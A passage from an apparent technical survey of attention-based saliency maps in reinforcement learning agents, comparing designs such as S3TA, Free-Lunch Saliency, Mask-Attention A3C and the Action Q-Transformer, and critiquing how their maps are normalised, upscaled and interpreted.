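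Unlike Sorokin and colleagues' agent, this one keeps the grid, so the layers that estimate state value and advantage still receive information about where each feature came from.

Yang and colleagues call the two maps "gazes" and found that they specialised. In Enduro, the first map stayed on the player's own car, while the second usually marked cars further up the road. When fog hid those cars, the second map drifted to the empty fields beside the track, and the agent crashed more often. In Ms. Pac-Man, one map followed the player's character while the other moved between ghosts, fruit and tunnel exits.

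An early version of the paper describes each map as a distinct line of reasoning. The equation does not support this, because the decision layers receive only the features multiplied by the sum of the two maps. That input does not show which map gave a location its weight, so swapping the maps would not change the agent's play. The maps do specialise, but only inside the attention layer. Having two maps does make it easier to give high weight to two places at once, because the weights in each softmax map sum to 1 separately.

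Yang and colleagues used a sigmoid in Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and a softmax in their other five Atari games. A softmax makes the weights across all locations add up to 1, whereas a sigmoid sets each location's weight between 0 and 1 independently. A weight of 0.5 is therefore half of the total weight in Enduro, but not necessarily in Seaquest.

### Weights that do not have to sum to one

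Free-Lunch Saliency (FLS), the attention module of Nikulin and colleagues, also sits between the convolutional and decision layers. Its Sparse version uses the standard convolutional layers of Atari agents and keeps the 7×7 grid. The Dense version uses a finer grid but needs sum-pooling to fit in a graphics card's memory.

The module computes each location's attention score from neighbouring locations as well as the location itself. It adds 150,017 parameters to the standard network, exactly the number in two 3×3 convolutions with 256 feature maps between them. Two such convolutions in a row draw on a 5×5 block of locations. Each location has a receptive field 36 pixels wide, so the block covers 68 of the screen's 84 pixels in each direction. However, Nikulin and colleagues' map shows only the 36-pixel patch for each weight, so an object outside a patch can cause it to be highlighted. They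 also tried 1×1 convolutions, which would avoid this problem, and found little difference in game score.

The final step turns scores into weights with the SoftPlus function, $\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$. Its output is always positive, close to zero for very negative scores, and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The weights are not divided by their total, so a high weight at one location does not lower the others.

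The difference is easiest to see with only four locations. Suppose their scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and that in another frame every score is 2 higher:

| Function | Weights for scores 2, 0, 0, −2 | Weights for scores 4, 2, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.776, 0.105, 0.105, 0.014 | 0.776, 0.105, 0.105, 0.014 |
| SoftPlus | 2.127, 0.693, 0.693, 0.127 | 4.018, 2.127, 2.127, 0.693 |
| Sigmoid | 0.881, 0.500, 0.500, 0.119 | 0.982, 0.881, 0.881, 0.500 |

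The softmax weights stay the same because adding 2 to every score multiplies every $e^{x_i}$ by $e^2$, which cancels out in the division. The SoftPlus weights all grow, and their total rises from 3.64 to 8.97. The sigmoid weights grow too, but they cannot exceed 1, so high scores become hard to tell apart.

A softmax map can therefore compare locations within a frame, but it is unreliable for comparing frames. If a new object appears at one of the locations that scored 0 and raises that location's score to 2, the softmax weight of the original object falls from 0.776 to 0.464, although its score has not changed. Someone watching a video of the maps would see the original object fade and might conclude that it had become less important to the agent. With SoftPlus, the original object's weight would stay at 2.127.

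Maps of SoftPlus weights can be compared between frames only if they use the same brightness scale. Plotting software often rescales each map so that its brightest point is 1. The weights in the table would then appear as 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.06 in one frame and as 1, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.17 in the other. Attention would look less focused in the second of these frames, even though its original weights are larger at every location.

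Comparing the size of SoftPlus weights between agents is not meaningful, because an agent would play exactly as before if we doubled all its attention weights and halved the parameters that the next layer applies to the weighted features.

The lack of normalisation also affects how to read a flat map. If all the parameters in the FLS module are zero, every score is zero and every weight is $\ln(1+e^0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, whatever is on the screen. The decision layers still receive the full grid of features, about 30% weaker than without the module, and can compensate with larger parameters, so the agent could play as well as one with no attention layer.

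A flat map therefore means that the attention layer is not selecting anything. Parts of the screen may still be important, and a perturbation map of the same agent could have sharp peaks. The same is true of a flat softmax map, where every weight on a 7×7 grid is about 0.02. Nikulin and colleagues also tried a version of SoftPlus that gives 1 instead of 0.693 for a score of zero, and found no significant effect on performance.

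### Separate maps for policy and value

The agents described so far use the same weighted features for all their outputs, so their maps cannot show whether a region matters to the choice of action or to the estimate of future reward. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Mask-Attention A3C, an actor-critic agent with one attention layer for the policy and another for the value.

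Both layers start from a shared grid of features, and each has its own convolution and its own mask:

$$F'_p = F_p \cdot M_p, \qquad F'_v = F_v \cdot M_v$$

The subscripts $p$ and $v$ stand for policy and value. A 1×1 convolution followed by a sigmoid produces the masks $M_p$ and $M_v$. The masked features $F'_p$ determine the action probabilities, and $F'_v$ determine the value.

Itaya and colleagues use a convolutional LSTM because an ordinary LSTM would turn the grid into a single vector, leaving no locations to mask. The convolutional LSTM preserves the layout by keeping a separate memory at each location and updating it by convolution. Because the memory carries over between frames, a mask can be bright where something was a few frames ago, even if the current frame shows nothing there.

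The two masks often differed. In Seaquest, the policy mask highlighted the oxygen gauge when the submarine was low on air and about to surface, but not once the tank was full. The value mask covered the whole gauge when the tank was full and a smaller part as the oxygen ran out. In Ms. Pac-Man, the value mask covered most of the screen at the start and shrank as the character ate the pellets. Itaya and colleagues conclude that the policy mask shows what matters to the current action, and the value mask shows what the agent recognises as a source of points.

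They also pasted a full oxygen gauge onto the screen while the submarine was rising for air. In the example they show, the policy mask was off the gauge in the next frame, but the submarine kept rising for two of the displayed frames and dived only in the frames where the value mask covered the whole gauge. The gauge clearly affected the agent's behaviour, but the action changed at the same time as the value mask. This does not fit their interpretation well, since the value branch does not choose the action. Memory of the nearly empty gauge may have delayed the policy's response.

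Itaya and colleagues tested whether the policy mask affects play by replacing it with $1 - M_p$, which swapped its bright and dark regions. Average scores fell by more than 90% in all six games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score dropped from 5,314 to 194, below the 248 that random actions earned.

The collapse in score when the mask is inverted shows that the agent depends on receiving features at roughly the strengths it saw in training, but not that the mask picks out the right places. A mask that is 0.9 everywhere selects nothing, yet inverting it would give 0.1 everywhere and make the features nine times weaker, so the score might well collapse too. A better control would move the high-weight regions elsewhere while keeping the same overall distribution of weights.

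### Attention agents whose maps are gradients

Nikulin and colleagues list nine earlier agents with built-in saliency, eight of which have trainable attention. For six of these eight, the designers displayed the attention weights directly or enlarged them to the size of the screen, although the details are sometimes unclear. For example, *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) describes a Q-network with soft attention, but Nikulin and colleagues could not find an exact account of how its maps were made. The maps of the other two agents with trainable attention use gradients.

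One of these is the agent of Yang and colleagues. They considered laying the 7×7 weights over the screen, but decided that this would put the highlights in the wrong places, because each location responds to an area much larger than one cell of a 7×7 grid. Instead, they take the highest score in each score map and compute its derivative with respect to the input frames $S$:

$$G_n = \left|\frac{\partial \max_i x_{n,i}}{\partial S}\right|$$

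They then convert the result to a black-and-white mask, because the original version looked fuzzy and uneven.

This map shows which pixels affect the highest attention score, but not how much they affect the Q-value, because the derivative stops at the attention layer. It also leaves out most of the attention weights, because only pixels in the receptive field of the top-scoring location can have a non-zero derivative. Each map therefore highlights a single region, and can look focused even when many locations have nearly the same weight and the layer is barely selecting among them.

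Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, use self-attention, which relates every location in a feature grid to every other location. In their main design, the self-attention layer follows the first convolution and adds its output to the original features. Each attention weight belongs to a pair of locations, so the layer does not provide a single number per location to display. The standard first convolution produces a 20×20 grid, which has $400 \times 400 = 160{,}000$ pairs.

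Manchin and colleagues draw the maps by applying Grad-CAM to the chosen action's score, because they thought the blur method required too much computation for a stack of four frames. In one Ms. Pac-Man sequence, the map is bright where a ghost was last visible, although the ghost is missing from the newest frame. They take this as evidence that the agent uses information from earlier frames.

Manchin and colleagues drew the same kind of map for their baseline agent, which has no attention layer. The map for the agent with self-attention had highlights around its character and on the far side of the maze, where enemies could appear, while the baseline's map had only a small highlight near its character. This comparison may show that self-attention changed what the network responds to, but it can't be used to judge whether attention weights make good saliency maps, because neither map uses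 those weights.

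## How does an agent that queries its own view produce maps?

An attention layer can also score locations by comparing each one with a query, a list of numbers that describes what to look for. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an Atari agent, S3TA, that works this way. The agent computes four queries from its memory at every step, so each frame gives four attention maps.

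### From a frame to four answers

S3TA takes in one colour frame of 210×160 pixels at a time. The first part of the network, the vision core, consists of convolutional layers followed by a convolutional LSTM, which keeps a separate memory at each location:

$$O_t,\ s_t = \mathrm{vis}(X_t,\ s_{t-1})$$

$X_t$ is the frame, $s_t$ is the vision core's memory, and $O_t$ is the core's output. The paper's main text mentions three convolutional layers, but the appendix gives sizes for only two, 8×8 filters with stride 4 and 4×4 filters with stride 2. The output is a grid of $27 \times 20 = 540$ locations with 128 numbers at each.

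This grid is much finer than the 7×7 grid of most attention agents. With the sizes in the appendix, each location draws on a patch of the current frame about 36 pixels wide, less than a quarter of the screen's width. In the 7×7 agents, a patch of the same size covers more than two-fifths of an 84-pixel screen. However, the convolutional LSTM passes information between neighbouring locations from one step to the next, so what the agent reads at a bright location may have been elsewhere on the screen a few steps earlier.

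The agent splits the 128 numbers at each location into a key of 8 and a value of 120. It compares queries with the keys, and each location returns its value. The agent also appends the same 64 numbers describing the location's position to the key and the value, which makes 72 numbers per key and 184 per value.

The queries come from a second LSTM, which also controls the agent's actions. A small network $Q$ turns that LSTM's state from the previous step, $h_{t-1}$, into four queries of 72 numbers each:

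$$q^1,\dots,q^4 = Q(h_{t-1})$$

The queries are computed from $h_{t-1}$, which predates the current frame, so the frame affects the maps only through the keys. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention and found that agents without it scored lower in most of the games they tried.

For each query $n$, the agent multiplies the query and the key at location $(i,j)$ number by number and adds up the products. A spatial softmax turns these scores into weights, and the answer $a^n$ is the weighted sum of the values:

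$$\tilde A^n_{ij} = \sum_l q^n_l K_{ijl}, \qquad A^n_{ij} = \frac{e^{\tilde A^n_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{\tilde A^n_{i'j'}}}, \qquad a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{ij} V_{ijc}$$

The index $l$ runs over the 72 numbers of a key, and $c$ runs over the 184 numbers of a value. An attention head is a query together with its map and its answer. A head's built-in map is $A^n$, which Mott and colleagues lay over the frame so that locations with a high weight look bright.

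Finally, the answers and the queries go into the second LSTM, together with the previous action and reward:

$$o_t,\ h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(a^1,\dots,a^4,\ q^1,\dots,q^4,\ h_{t-1})$$

Further layers turn the output $o_t$ into the policy and the value.

The current frame affects the agent's decision only through the four answers. The four maps remain separate, unlike those of Yang and colleagues, whose agent adds its two weight maps together before the decision layers. In S3TA, the LSTM receives each answer in its own set of inputs, so swapping two answers would generally change what the agent does. The maps don't show all the information the agent uses, because the LSTM's memory, the previous action and the previous reward bypass the attention step.

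### Why the sum is a bottleneck

Before the sum, the 540 locations hold $540 \times 120 = 64{,}800$ numbers describing what is on the screen. The four answers together hold 480, less than 1% as many.

Suppose one of the 120 numbers at each grid position is 1 where there is a ghost and 0 everywhere else. If a head spreads its weight evenly over the grid, that number in the answer is $1/540$, or about 0.002, and the ghost almost disappears. If the head puts 90% of its weight on the ghost, the number is 0.9. This creates an incentive to concentrate the weights during training, and that incentive is missing in agents that pass the whole weighted grid to their decision layers.

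The pressure is weaker when a head only has to summarize a large area. The sum keeps the 120 numbers separate, so one number can track ghosts and another pellets, and a head with broad weights can return the average of each. Mott and colleagues found that some heads had sharply concentrated weights and others had diffuse ones. A diffuse map in S3TA may therefore belong to a head that supplies useful information about a large area.

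Because this is sum-pooling, it also discards the layout of the screen. The agent therefore has to add position back, in the form of the 64 numbers at each location, which Mott and colleagues call the spatial basis. Each number is a product of one wave running down the grid and one running across it, for example

$$S_{ij,(u,v)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi u i}{h}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi v j}{w}\right)$$

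where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid, and $u$ and $v$ set how quickly each wave repeats. There are eight waves in each direction, four cosines and four sines, which gives $8 \times 8 = 64$ products. These numbers are fixed and do not change during training.

Using several frequencies helps when a head divides its weight between two places. For example, a head might put equal weight on columns 5 and 15 of a grid 20 columns wide. For the horizontal wave with $v=1$, the cosine is 0.71 at column 5 and −0.71 at column 15, so the answer contains their average, 0. Putting all the weight on column 10 would also give 0. For $v=2$, columns 5 and 15 still average 0, but column 10 gives −1, so the LSTM can distinguish the two cases.

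The spatial basis also lets S3TA's memory select a location directly, which memory cannot do in Sorokin and colleagues' agent. For example, a query can match the position numbers of the upper left corner, whatever is displayed there.

### "What" and "where"

The first 8 numbers of a query are compared with the features, and the other 64 with the spatial basis. The score of each location is therefore the sum of two parts:

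$$\mathrm{what}_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{8} q_l K_{ijl}, \qquad \mathrm{where}_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{64} q_{8+l}\, S_{ijl}$$

If the "where" part of a query is zero, the query finds an object anywhere on the screen, and the position numbers in the answer give its location. If the "what" part is zero, the query selects a fixed place, and the rest of the answer describes what is there. A query can also use both parts, for example to find enemies in the upper left of the screen.

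Mott and colleagues display the split with coloured maps. They subtract the "where" score from the "what" score at each location, limit the difference to between $-\log 10$ and $\log 10$, and multiply it by the attention weight:

$$C_{ij} = A_{ij}\cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{what}_{ij}-\mathrm{where}_{ij},\ -\log 10,\ \log 10\big)$$

Mott and colleagues chose the limit because a difference of $\log 10$ in the scores becomes a factor of ten after the softmax takes exponentials. Positive values appear in red, negative values in blue, and values near zero in white. The researchers read white as an even balance between the two parts, but the formula also gives a value near zero wherever the attention weight is tiny, so white can also mean that the head is ignoring a location.

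The colours can also misrepresent why a location gets a high weight. Suppose the "what" score is 13 at every location, while the "where" score is 10 at one location and 0 at the rest. The softmax gives that location about 98% of the weight, entirely because of its "where" score, since adding 13 to every location's score doesn't change the weights. But the map colours the location red, for "what", because 13 is more than 10. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before comparing the two parts would fix this.

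Mott and colleagues show coloured maps for three of the four heads in a sequence from the racing game Enduro. One head scans the horizon with a mixture of "what" and "where", and its map turns red once it is following a car. The second map is mostly blue and stays on the road just ahead of the player's car. The third is mostly red and covers the player's car and the score.

### Sprites, paths and trip wires

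Mott and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the maps and in videos of play. The most common pattern was high weight on sprites, the movable figures in a game. In most games, at least one head followed the player's character, and others covered enemies, objects to collect and the score display.

Mott and colleagues observed a second pattern in Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, where the player moves through a maze seen from above. The bright region moved along corridors leading away from the player's character, as if tracing routes the character might take. When the region reached a ghost, the agent traced or took a different route. They call this forward planning or scanning.

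The third pattern, which they call a trip wire, is a spot of high weight at a place that a moving object may cross. In Space Invaders, two such spots move with the player's ship, one on each side, and when a bullet reaches one, the ship moves the other way. In Breakout, the weight is first spread around the ball and then narrows to a point on its path. When the ball reaches that point, the paddle starts to move towards it.

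These descriptions come from selected frames and videos, and the paper does not count how often each pattern occurred. Calling a spot a trip wire implies that the query selects a place, that an object crosses it, and that the crossing causes the action. The coloured maps give some evidence for the first claim, and the videos show the second. The third is harder to establish, because a bullet close to the ship is a good reason to move anyway, and another head may be tracking the bullet. A direct test would replace the trip-wire head's answer at the moment of crossing with its answer from an empty frame and check whether the ship still moves.

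The "planning" interpretation has a similar problem. Corridors near the character contain the pellets it is about to eat and the ghosts about to reach it, so a head that only covered nearby objects would also follow the corridors. Supporting the planning interpretation would require evidence that the route traced on the map predicts the agent's route better than the agent's current direction does.

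Trip wires illustrate a possible advantage of built-in maps. Before the bullet arrives, the spot is black background, so the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues would give it a score near zero, whereas an attention weight can be high at an empty location. Mott and colleagues argue more generally that perturbation maps cannot reveal decisions that depend on something being absent.

### Choosing ten patches

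S3TA reduces the screen to weighted sums to which every location contributes a little. The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) instead picks ten small patches of the image and passes only their positions to the part that chooses the action.

The agent shrinks each colour frame to 96×96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7×7 pixels, each described by $7 \times 7 \times 3 = 147$ numbers. With the patches as the rows of a matrix $X$, it computes

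$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\top}}{\sqrt{147}}\right), \qquad I_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$$

The trained matrices $W_k$ and $W_q$ reduce each patch to a key and a query of four numbers each. The softmax makes each row of $A$ sum to one, so Tang and colleagues describe the step as voting, in which each patch divides one vote among all the patches and $I_j$ is the total that patch $j$ receives. The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes.

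The agent then discards the contents of the ten patches it has kept. An LSTM with 16 units receives the row and column of each patch's centre, 20 numbers in all, and outputs the action. The whole agent has 3,667 parameters, while a conventional agent that Tang and colleagues used for comparison has 445,955. Ranking patches and dropping all but ten has no useful derivative, so they trained the agent with an evolutionary method, which tries many random variations of the parameters and moves towards those that score best.

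The agent averaged 914 points in CarRacing, a driving game seen from above, where 900 counts as solving the task. In DoomTakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs in a room, it averaged 1,125 points, and the threshold for solving the task is 750.

The map consists of the ten selected patches, drawn in white over the frame, and shows exactly which positions the LSTM receives. The other 519 patches also contribute to the ranking, so changing one of them can change which patches are selected. An object's appearance affects the action only through the ranking.

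In CarRacing, the patches were mostly on the edges of the road and moved to the bends before the car turned. In DoomTakeCover, they covered fireballs and monsters, but also the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially a portrait of the player's character. The portrait is irrelevant to dodging, but Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent uses it as a fixed point for estimating the distance to fireballs. That would make sense for a controller that receives only positions.

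Tang and colleagues also altered the games without retraining the agent. In CarRacing, the agent scored 866 with different background colours, 900 with black bars at the sides of the screen, and 898 with a red blob beside the track. The conventional agent's score fell from 865 to 505, 615 and 855 respectively. These results support the map in one respect, because the agent rarely highlighted the background and moderate changes to it made little difference. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit attention-based methods. When they drew a second lane next to the real one, the highlighted patches moved to the false lane and the car drove onto it.

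In another experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the grass around the road with random noise and trained new agents in that environment. The ten patches were always on the noise and never on the road, yet the agent averaged 577 points, which corresponds to covering roughly two-thirds of the track. Tang and colleagues call this a noise-avoiding policy. The controller apparently uses the positions of the noisy patches to infer where the road is not. The map correctly shows which patches the agent used, but someone looking only at the map would wrongly conclude that the agent was ignoring the road.

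### One query for each action

A transformer is a network built from layers of self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same set of locations. Each layer updates the features at every location by adding a weighted mixture of the features at all locations.

Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Action Q-Transformer*, attached a transformer to Rainbow, the deep Q-network that Yang and colleagues also used. Convolutional layers first produce a 7×7 grid of features. A part called the encoder applies self-attention to the 49 locations, and its output determines the state value. A second part, the decoder, has one query for each available action. It computes

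$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\mathrm{act}}F_{\mathrm{en}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)F_{\mathrm{en}}$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{act}}$ contains the action queries, $F_{\mathrm{en}}$ is the encoder's output and $d$ is the length of a query. The result determines the advantage of each action, and the agent combines the advantages with the state value to get the Q-values.

This design links its maps to specific outputs more fully than S3TA does. The encoder's map corresponds to the state value, and each row of the decoder's softmax corresponds to one action. The action queries come from trained parameters, not memory, so the query for "left" is the same in every frame and only the features it is compared with change.

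| | S3TA | Patch selection | Action Q-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the queries | Memory of earlier steps | Patches of the current frame | Trained parameters, one query per action |
| Locations | 540 | 529 | 49 |
| Input to the decision layers | Four weighted sums | Positions of ten patches | One weighted sum per action, and the encoder's grid for the state value |
| Map | One per query | Ten patches | One per action, and one for the state value |

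Itaya and colleagues tested the agent on 17 Atari games. It outscored Rainbow in some, including Breakout, but not in others, including Seaquest. Its Seaquest score improved when the first half of its training also taught it to match the Q-values of an already trained Rainbow agent.

The paper judges the maps by eye. In one Breakout frame, the map for "right" is bright to the right of the paddle and the map for "left" is bright to its left. In another, with the ball approaching, all four maps are bright on the paddle, and brighter for actions with higher Q-values. The paper concludes that the agent recognises where each action will take the paddle. An easy check would be to compare the maps for "fire" and doing nothing, which should match because the two actions have the same effect in the frames shown, but the paper does not make this comparison.

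Itaya and colleagues' reading of Seaquest is less convincing. According to their text, the map for "up and right" highlights a fish at the upper left, and the map for "down and right" highlights one at the lower left. They say the fish lie in the direction the submarine would move, but this is true only vertically, unless they mixed up left and right in the text.

### Why stacked layers blur the meaning of a weight

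The decoder of the Action Q-Transformer compares its queries with features that the encoder has already processed. The features at the paddle's location may contain information about the ball, so a high weight on the paddle could mean that the ball matters.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to estimate how much of each original input is left at each location. A self-attention layer adds its mixture to the features already there. They therefore average the layer's attention matrix $W_l$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for each location keeping its own features, and multiply the results from layer to layer:

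$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \tilde A_l = A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}$$

They call $\tilde A_l$ attention rollout. Suppose a screen has two locations, one with the paddle and one with the ball. In the encoder, the paddle's location gives a weight of 0.1 to itself and 0.9 to the ball's location, while the ball's location gives all its weight to itself. After this layer, the features at the paddle's location are 55% paddle and 45% ball. An action query then gives 0.8 to the paddle's location and 0.2 to the ball's. The attention map is four times brighter on the paddle than on the ball, but the ball contributes more, with $0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.56$ compared to $0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.44$ from the paddle.

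Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that reads part of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, measured the effect on the prediction, and correlated these effects with the attention weights at the position where the network makes its prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the words in the same order.

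| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

From the second layer on, the plain attention weights reveal little about which words matter. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) directly measures the mixing, also in a language model. In the last two layers, 30% of words were no longer the largest contributor to the features at their own position.

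Rollout only partly solves the problem, because it ignores the size of the features and the other layers between the attention steps, and it averages over heads. In a second language model, trained to classify sentiment, plain attention weights and rollout both correlated weakly with gradients in the last layer (0.09 and 0.13). Both tests show that the problem exists, but they used text, so they don't show how large it is in an agent. It should be smaller in S3TA than in a deep transformer, because S3TA has a single attention step over convolutional features.

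The network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a deep transformer policy trained on games of self-play, with 15 layers of 24 heads each, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Each of the 64 squares is one location, so the network computes $15 \times 24 = 360$ attention matrices of 64×64 for every position. No single matrix is the map of what the network uses, so *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also relies on activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from a run on an altered board into a run on the original and measure how the output changes.

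### Recent transformer policies: pictures and measurements

Many attention maps published in 2025 and 2026 come from vision-language-action models, transformers that take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Most of these models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but their maps raise the same problems.

Some of the evidence is purely visual. *WorldGuide* (2026) shows the attention from action tokens, the units from which the model computes movements, to image patches in several simulated kitchens. The maps are bright on the objects in use and dim on walls and worktops, which the paper interprets as "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Attention maps cannot establish this, because immunity depends on what the robot does when distractors change. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) shows similar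 maps for several layers but more cautiously calls the result a qualitative trend.

*VLA-Trace* (2026) measures the share of attention that falls on the relevant objects and the robot. It averages the attention weights over the action tokens and locates each object using the simulator's records. This gives a number that can be compared between models, instead of an impression. Because the number shows only whether the map is in a sensible place, the paper also disables parts of the model in a knockout analysis.

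To find out whether highly weighted patches matter, researchers have to change them. *Beyond Attention Magnitude* (2026) removed the image tokens with the highest weights and found that whether those tokens mattered depended on the task. In the MoveNear task, they were the important ones, as expected. In the Drawer task, the result was the opposite, and removing them seemed to rid the model of noise.

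Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random combinations of image regions, measure how far the predicted movement shifts, and attribute the shift to the blurred regions. This produces a perturbation map much like those of RISE. They also calculate what share of the most important regions belongs to the background, and report that this share predicts how well a policy performs in new surroundings. They chose this method partly because attention weights in current models fall mainly on irrelevant regions such as the background.

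A heat map drawn over the image patches would leave out any attention given to register tokens, which are extra units in the transformer that do not correspond to any part of the image. In *RetoVLA* (2025), these tokens received consistently high attention whether the robot succeeded or failed, and replacing them with random noise lowered its success rate.

Choosing a layer is another problem. *DTP* (2026) avoids it by adding up the maps from all layers, giving more weight to layers that direct more of their attention to the image. Unlike rollout, this sum does not trace how information mixes from one layer to the next, so a bright patch may still reflect information from another part of the image.

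Transformers trained by reward often have the same ambiguity. The robot policy in *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) uses trained queries to select information from image patches, much as the Action Q-Transformer does. But a large pretrained transformer first mixes information across the patches, so the queries' attention weights would not be a reliable map of the camera image.

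Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with a four-layer transformer on CoinRun, a platform game, but made its saliency maps with Grad-CAM and relevance propagation instead of attention weights. The Grad-CAM maps covered 35.2% of the frame, compared with 33.0% for a similar agent without a transformer. Pandev credits self-attention with broadening the agent's focus, but the difference is small and comes from one game, and an agent with a different exploration method and no transformer had the broadest maps, at 37.6%.

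## What does a built-in map cost in score, and how sharp is it?

Researchers have to enlarge an attention layer's grid of weights to overlay it on the screen, and the method affects where the highlights appear. A finer grid gives a sharper map, but in the Free-Lunch Saliency (FLS) experiments, the agents with the finest grid scored lower than the standard network in five of six games.

### Enlarging the grid

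Many Atari agents use the same three convolutional layers, including the baseline and the Sparse FLS agent of Nikulin and colleagues. The table shows the side length of an 84×84 frame after each layer.

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Locations per side | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing of fields (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 36 | 8 |

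Each layer widens the receptive field by (filter width − 1) times the pixel spacing of the grid below it. The second layer's field is therefore $8 + 3 \times 4 = 20$ pixels wide, and the third's is $20 + 2 \times 8 = 36$. The seven fields in a row start 8 pixels apart, from pixel 0 to pixel 48, and the last covers pixels 48 to 84.

Plain upscaling stretches the 7×7 grid to fill the frame without accounting for any of this, so each location becomes a cell 12 pixels wide. The last column's cell spans pixels 72 to 84 and is centred on pixel 78, but its receptive field is centred on pixel 66.

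| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of receptive field | 18 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 50 | 58 | 66 |
| Centre of upscaled cell | 6 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 54 | 66 | 78 |
| Shift | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |

Upscaling pushes highlights outwards from the middle of the screen, by up to a seventh of its width. The error can be larger for a particular object. If the last column has a high weight because of a ball at pixel 50, the highlight starts 22 pixels to the right of the ball.

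In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Tien Pham and Angelo Cangelosi derive a general formula for this displacement. Suppose an image is $W$ pixels wide and the grid's receptive fields are $L$ pixels wide and $S$ pixels apart. Their formula can be rearranged as

$$D_x = (mS + l) - \Big(m + \frac{l}{L}\Big)\frac{W}{N}, \qquad N = \frac{W-L}{S} + 1$$

where $m$ is the column, counting from 0, $l$ is a pixel's position within the receptive field, and $N$ is the number of columns. The first term is the pixel's true position, and the second is the place where upscaling paints it. For the centre of the last column in the standard network, $m = 6$, $l = 18$ and $W/N = 12$, so $D_x = 66 - 78 = -12$. The minus sign means that the highlight is too far to the right.

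If $L = S$, the fields do not overlap, $W/N$ equals $S$, and the displacement is zero everywhere. Pham and Cangelosi base their own agent on this case.

Nikulin and colleagues keep the overlapping receptive fields but draw the map differently. For each grid location, they paint a 36×36 square over its receptive field, with brightness proportional to the attention weight, and add up the squares where they overlap. They implement this as a transposed convolution, which uses the convolution's geometry to map the grid back onto the image. They describe this as a compromise between upscaling and a Jacobian map of the attention weights, which would be mathematically sounder but extremely noisy.

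This puts the highlights in the right place but makes them large. One square covers 18% of the frame, and the picture doesn't show which part of the square mattered. The overlaps also distort the brightness. Only one receptive field reaches each corner, while up to 25 cover a pixel near the centre, so if all 49 weights were equal, the picture would be up to 25 times brighter near the centre than in the corners. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of fields that cover it would fix this, but Nikulin and colleagues do not describe such a step.

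### Scores with and without the FLS module

Nikulin and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method that keeps each change to the policy small. They used six Atari games and left out Pong because many agents reach its maximum score of 21. For each game and design, they trained five agents from different random seeds for 50 million steps, using the default settings of a public PPO implementation. Each agent then played 8,192 test episodes.

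The table gives the mean scores and their spreads. The region-sensitive agents use the two-map attention module of Yang and colleagues, which Nikulin and colleagues retrained with PPO.

| Game | No attention | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS | Region-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 ± 2,569 | 6,634 ± 2,361 | 866 ± 415 | 583 ± 185 |
| Breakout | 618 ± 209 | 624 ± 211 | 532 ± 173 | 605 ± 202 |
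| Enduro | 3,808 ± 1,670 | 5,094 ± 1,876 | 2,114 ± 2,164 | 3,851 ± 1,677 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 ± 1,701 | 5,421 ± 1,517 | 4,977 ± 1,253 | 3,943 ± 1,435 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 ± 37 | 2,440 ± 382 | 1,368 ± 517 | 1,670 ± 372 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 ± 3,627 | 9,359 ± 13,230 | 1,549 ± 831 | 2,562 ± 1,339 |

Sparse FLS has a higher mean score than the network without attention in every game except BeamRider, where it is 5% lower. Dense FLS matches that network in Ms. Pac-Man, but scores 14% lower in Breakout and an eighth as much in BeamRider.

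The region-sensitive agents also did very badly in BeamRider, but this is weak evidence about Yang and colleagues' original agent, which learned with Rainbow. The cause is unclear. It could be the softmax weights, but a version of Sparse FLS whose weights also sum to one scored 6,584 in the same game.

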